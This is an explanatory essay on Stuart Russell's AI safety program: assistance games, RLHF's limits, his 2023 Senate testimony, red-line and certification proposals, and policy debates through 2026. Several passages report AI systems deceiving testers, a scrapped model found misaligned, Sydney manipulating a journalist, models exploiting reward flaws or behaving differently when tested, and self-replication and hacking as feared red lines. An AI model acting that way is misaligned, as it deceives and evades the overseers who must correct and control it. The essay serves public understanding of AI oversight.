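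A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing in this game, because most of its early attempts placed the wrong blocks. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, first predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. With a simulated partner, it built 26 percent of the house and cut the partner's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert helper built 3 percent and saved the partner about four actions.

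Then real people built the same house alone and with different assistants, in random order, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from correction. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others. This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before. However, human preferences are rarely as definite as the plan of a house.

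Newer theoretical work suggests that the way people communicate can also help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes cases where different goals call for some of the same actions. Suppose a cook who wants soup must start with onions, while a cook who wants stew may start with onions or carrots. If a robot thinks the two dishes equally likely and sees the cook pick up onions, it can raise its estimate for soup only to two-thirds. But if the cook chooses actions that make the goal clear, and the robot knows this, a cook who wants stew would pick up carrots, so picking up onions shows that the cook wants soup. The paper proposes one step of this kind of teaching and interpretation, and gives conditions under which that step is enough to solve the whole game optimally.

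None of these games includes people who disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing objectives for later research. In the book, Russell imagines a household robot that leaves its tired owner to make her own dinner because people abroad need its help more. Yet a robot loyal only to its owner might harm everyone else. He prefers to start by giving everyone's preferences equal weight. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he called the plurality of human values "far from impossible to handle" and gave as an example a machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. But adding utilities requires a common scale, and behavior alone doesn't show whether one person's wish is stronger than another's. Russell also points out that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without endangering humanity. That makes the problem less urgent for human survival, though mistakes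 would still matter to the people who lose out.

### Current models and the October 2026 interview

As far as is publicly known, no leading company trains its main models as players in an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant method as pretraining on large amounts of data, then imitation of good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. RLHF uses human behavior as evidence of what people want, in line with Russell's third principle. But it then trains the model to score well on what people approved of, and people sometimes approve of answers that only look good. It also gives the model little reason to ask what a user meant. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched but had not yet built a version of their method for language models, in which the model would help a simulated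 user over a whole conversation without knowing the task at the start.

The industry's plans in late 2026 still relied heavily on improving the scoring. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview with Christiano, the inventor of RLHF. Christiano expects that improving graders and fixing models that exploit flaws in their rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

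Russell's October 2026 interview came a week after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, and Russell commented, "I think it's about time". In the interview, he regretted the term "value alignment" and called perfect alignment unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run on its own, InternetUA reported.

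The book depends on the same claim, so the headline doesn't mean that he had given up on the book's program. If designers could specify human preferences perfectly in advance, the standard model would be safe and the second principle would be unnecessary. Because they can't, Russell wants machines that keep learning and remain open to correction. In the off-switch game, a machine that is certain it has the right objective would overrule any person who ever makes mistakes. Treating "alignment" as a finished state encourages developers to aim for that certainty.

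## What has Russell told the Senate and the public, and how has it fared?

Since 2023 Russell has urged governments to keep AI systems off the market until their developers show that the systems are safe. Some of his smaller proposals are now law in the European Union, China or California, but no government requires the kind of proof he asked for. He also told the Senate what he thought AI still lacked. Models have since advanced much more than that account suggested, but the way they advanced makes it hard to judge whether his prediction was right.

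### The hearing of July 2023

Russell testified on July 25, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and pioneer of deep learning. Days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable and said he wanted the hearing to lead to real laws.

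The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that the witnesses agreed on a good deal. Amodei wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders. His most urgent concern was that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. Bengio asked for licenses, independent audits and research on defenses against rogue AI. Russell also supported licensing and outside testing, and said governments should recall systems that break the rules. He answered "No" when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

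His written testimony, which CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), spends many pages on biased decisions, disinformation, lost jobs and manipulation by social media, all harms that AI was already causing. Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by serving them, because people with more extreme tastes are easier to predict. He based this on theory and simulations. He said that secretive companies had made large experiments impossible, and that one platform had negotiated with his group for three years and then withdrawn. Yet in his opening statement he said flatly that the algorithms had learned to manipulate users and polarize societies, which is more than simulations can establish.

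Language models had brought newer harms. Russell said they could write disinformation tailored to one person and then do the same "for a million people before lunch". Students at MIT had obtained advice from chatbots on potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Russell wrote that systems that defame real people or give guidance on biological weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", a rule that, taken literally, would have removed ChatGPT from sale in 2023.

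### Goals that nobody can inspect

Russell also made the less familiar claim that language models may be forming goals of their own and that nobody can find out what those goals are. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and people choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an argument or selling a product. A model that imitates the words well may therefore learn the purposes too, much as a model trained on text in several languages learns each of them. Something in a conversation could then activate one of these purposes, and the model would choose its words to achieve it.

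His example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. It told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes. Russell says this is worse than the King Midas problem, in which people at least know what objective they gave the machine.

The Sydney transcript is some evidence that the model had goals, but it isn't conclusive. A model might produce the same lines by continuing a romantic dialogue in the most likely way, without having anything worth calling a goal. Russell allowed for this by writing only that models "may" have goals. But he was too pessimistic about detection. OpenAI's tests on the model it scrapped in autumn 2026 revealed deception before release, and Google DeepMind's probes can pick up some signs of misuse in Gemini. His basic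 complaint still holds, because these methods find particular kinds of bad behavior but don't give developers a list of what a model is trying to do.

### What he thought was missing

In 2023 Russell considered language models "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but he thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He argued that the models had no memory beyond the text in front of them. They passed their input through a fixed number of layers before producing output, so they couldn't deliberate for long or make complex plans. They also couldn't reliably add long numbers, despite having seen millions of examples. He wrote that nobody had even the beginning of an idea of how a language model could do something similar to the work of the builders of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves after centuries of accumulated physics.

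Russell said that AGI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and he named three:

- a design that necessarily gives the system a consistent internal model of the world, instead of just a text predictor;
- a truly cumulative approach to learning and discovery;
- a way to plan and manage activity over long periods.

Planning has improved a great deal. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not reliably.

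AI has become better at making discoveries too. AI systems have proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. These proofs required building on earlier work, which Russell had doubted models could do. LIGO also required decades of engineering, fundraising and persuasion, so the comparison isn't exact. As far as is publicly known, a released model mostly doesn't learn from its work as a scientist does over a career. It can keep notes, but lasting improvement usually requires its developer to train another version.

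The world model is the hardest of the three to judge. Language models now contradict themselves much less than the ChatGPT of 2022, which said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger. But good answers don't show that a system has a consistent model of the world. Russell asked for a design that guarantees one, and no leading developer offers that guarantee.

None of this cleanly tests his prediction, because developers didn't rely on scale alone. Today's systems are also trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks, whereas the models of 2023 mainly imitated text. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gets around the fixed number of layers. They also use tools such as calculators, code and files, which make up for weak arithmetic and short memory. Nobody has scaled up the 2023 methods by the same amount without these additions,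 so Russell may be right that scale "by itself" would fall short.

But the additions are hard to describe as the breakthroughs he had in mind. Reinforcement learning is an old idea, which he himself traced in his testimony to a 1950s program that learned draughts. Adding known techniques to very large models took developers further than a senator would have expected from his account of the missing pieces. He did mention that several groups were trying to get around the weaknesses, and that Google hoped to combine language models with reinforcement learning.

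He also warned the Senate against relying on anyone's forecast. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is better to prepare early and have time to spare. His policy advice never depended on AGI being far away, and faster progress than he expected makes it more urgent.

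### What he asked for

Russell grouped his proposals under five headings:

1. Urgent rules for current problems. Governments would license providers and register AI systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. People would have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. Researchers would get access to company data, and no algorithm could decide to kill a human being.
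2. Basic safety requirements. A system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people would leave the market immediately. Providers would also need a working way to shut down a system and all its copies.
3. A new agency. It would write rules itself, since Congress can't pass bills as fast as the field changes. The EU had needed a whole new section of its draft AI Act because language models became important while it was drafting.
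4. International coordination, through a body perhaps modeled on those for nuclear energy or civil aviation.
5. Safety research, including work on assistance games. Russell admitted that these were far from ready to serve as a template that the law could require.

In December 2023 he reduced this to one principle for a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Because "safe" is too vague to test, he asked for proofs, at a minimum, that a system won't cross certain "red lines". His examples were self-replication, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. If a system crossed one, the authorities would shut it down and remove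 it from sale. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it.

Red lines are meant to change companies' incentives. Russell told a technology festival in September 2023 that they put "the existential risk on the company", as Fortune (2023) reported. A developer that could lose its product has a strong reason to fund research on controlling that product.

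### Can anyone meet the standard?

One objection is that nobody can prove such things about a large neural network. Russell mostly agrees about the state of the science, but he considers this the provider's problem. Continuing his comparison with nuclear power, he told the Senate that existing safety methods "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He also said at the hearing that developers might plead that language models have no notion of truth, but that "this is no excuse". In other industries, he wrote, a provider that can't meet the criteria can't sell the product, and "so be it".

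This is a fair reply if the question is who should bear the risk. But his December rule, applied strictly, would in effect ban large language models until researchers discover how to prove things about them. Compliance with some of the red lines would also be hard to prove for any software, not just neural networks. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends on facts about the person it describes, so no analysis of the model alone could guarantee that it will never defame anyone.

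The comparisons also don't quite support a demand for proof. Aircraft makers test the parts, calculate how failures could combine and then fly the plane, but they don't prove mathematically that it can't crash. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Medicine is a closer match, since regulators approve some drugs on the basis of good trial results even though nobody fully understands how they work. But an AI model, unlike a drug, can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, and may behave differently when it does. The comparisons make a good case for requiring the seller to provide independent evidence of safety before release, but they don't establish what evidence would be enough.

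Open models pose a different problem because anyone with a copy can edit it or run it with other software. According to the December statement itself, it is "trivially easy" to remove an open model's safety training. Termination code would probably be no harder to remove.

In his July testimony, Russell made a more promising proposal, to build the check into the chips. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could require hardware that runs a program only if it has an approved signature or, better, a proof of safety that the chip can verify. Such hardware would run only programs known to be safe, whereas today's computers run anything not known to be malicious. Russell called the change "a huge lift". It would also give whoever approves the signatures great power over what people may do with their own computers. Proofs of safety would have to be developed before chips could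 check them.

The rules would burden smaller firms more than large ones. Russell pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits and that some 50,000 new ones open every year anyway. That answers a complaint about licenses, but a rigorous safety case for a large model would cost far more than a permit, and the companies that already dominate the market are best able to pay. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley called it a "huge, huge problem" that a handful of companies and governments control the technology. Russell's rules could concentrate control further unless they exempted small and weak systems or a public body paid for testing.

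He also denied that safety and innovation conflict, arguing that an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". He overlooked the harm that delay can cause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If certification takes an extra year, it may prevent a disaster, but it may also delay a cure.

### What has become law

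The EU has adopted the most of what Russell proposed. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. An AI Office within the Commission supervises them. Russell was one of many people who advised the Act's early drafters. Under the Act, these developers must test and document their models, but they don't have to prove them safe or get a safety certificate before release.

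China requires companies to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and to have the chatbots' security assessed. It also requires labels on AI-generated content. These rules are the closest to the licensing and registration Russell has proposed, but they serve political censorship as well as safety. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Russell supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A weaker California law has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

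Russell's other proposals have fared worse. The United States has no federal AI regulator of the kind he described, and no international body can enforce safety rules on developers. Russell had suggested banning AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons as an achievable first step. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions, but this was a political statement, not a treaty.

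### Open letters and the Musk trial

Russell also signed shorter public appeals while he was making detailed proposals to lawmakers. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. He defended the letter in The Guardian on April 2, arguing that governments must step in if technology companies refuse to see the risks (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm*, 2023).

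That May he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Company leaders were much more willing to say that the danger is serious than to accept a rule that would stop their own work. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed the statement, but neither joined Russell and some 800 others who called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely, as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reported.

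Russell blames the AI companies' leaders less for their character than for their situation. He said their investors would not tolerate second thoughts. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else did. In an interview for Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell interpreted their statements as "signaling to the government" that it should step in. One chief executive had told him that the government wouldn't do so until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. According to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Russell compared the race to Russian roulette in February 2026 and again said that the companies' leaders wanted to disarm but couldn't do so alone.

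In May 2026 Russell gave expert evidence for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded, over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Russell charged $5,000 an hour, and the judge excluded part of his evidence. The fee is a reason to read his evidence with some care, although he had been giving the same warnings for years without a fee. Musk was also an awkward ally, because he had recommended *Human Compatible* on his social network X while his company xAI was trying to build AGI.

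### Certification or a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down how fast they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Amodei compared the idea to the safety car in Formula One, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. According to a summary by InternetUA, he wanted independent safety evaluators inside the companies, common standards for leading developers in democracies, and an attempt to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement.

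Russell, whom the same article calls president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, rejected the comparison. He said a slowdown buys time but leaves everyone hoping that it is enough. He likened it to Boeing releasing a new plane every year in the hope of finishing the tests, whereas a plane actually flies only after it has passed them all and received a certificate, even if that takes more than a year. In October he again called for mandatory state certification before any release, InternetUA reported.

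He also quantified the standard, saying the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about one in 100 million a year. He said some company leaders estimate the risk at between one in ten and one in five. Even spread over ten years, the lower estimate comes to about 1 percent a year, a million times his limit.

Testing alone could not show that a system meets this limit. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million, a regulator would need about 300 million years of failure-free operation, added up across separate systems. The evidence would have to come from understanding the design, and developers of large neural networks lack that understanding. Russell's certificate, like his red lines of 2023, would therefore probably stop the most advanced systems for some time. He accepts this, and argues that humanity is entitled to halt a technology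 that becomes unacceptably dangerous, whatever investors have already spent.

The two men's positions are closer than they seem. Russell noted that Amodei also wrote in his essay that a model that reaches a certain level of capability should need certificates showing that it meets set safety criteria. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They still disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Amodei would let development continue at a slower pace, while Russell would not allow any model to be released until it meets the criteria. President Donald Trump opposes both approaches. By September he had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as "fake" and said that legal limits would only help China.
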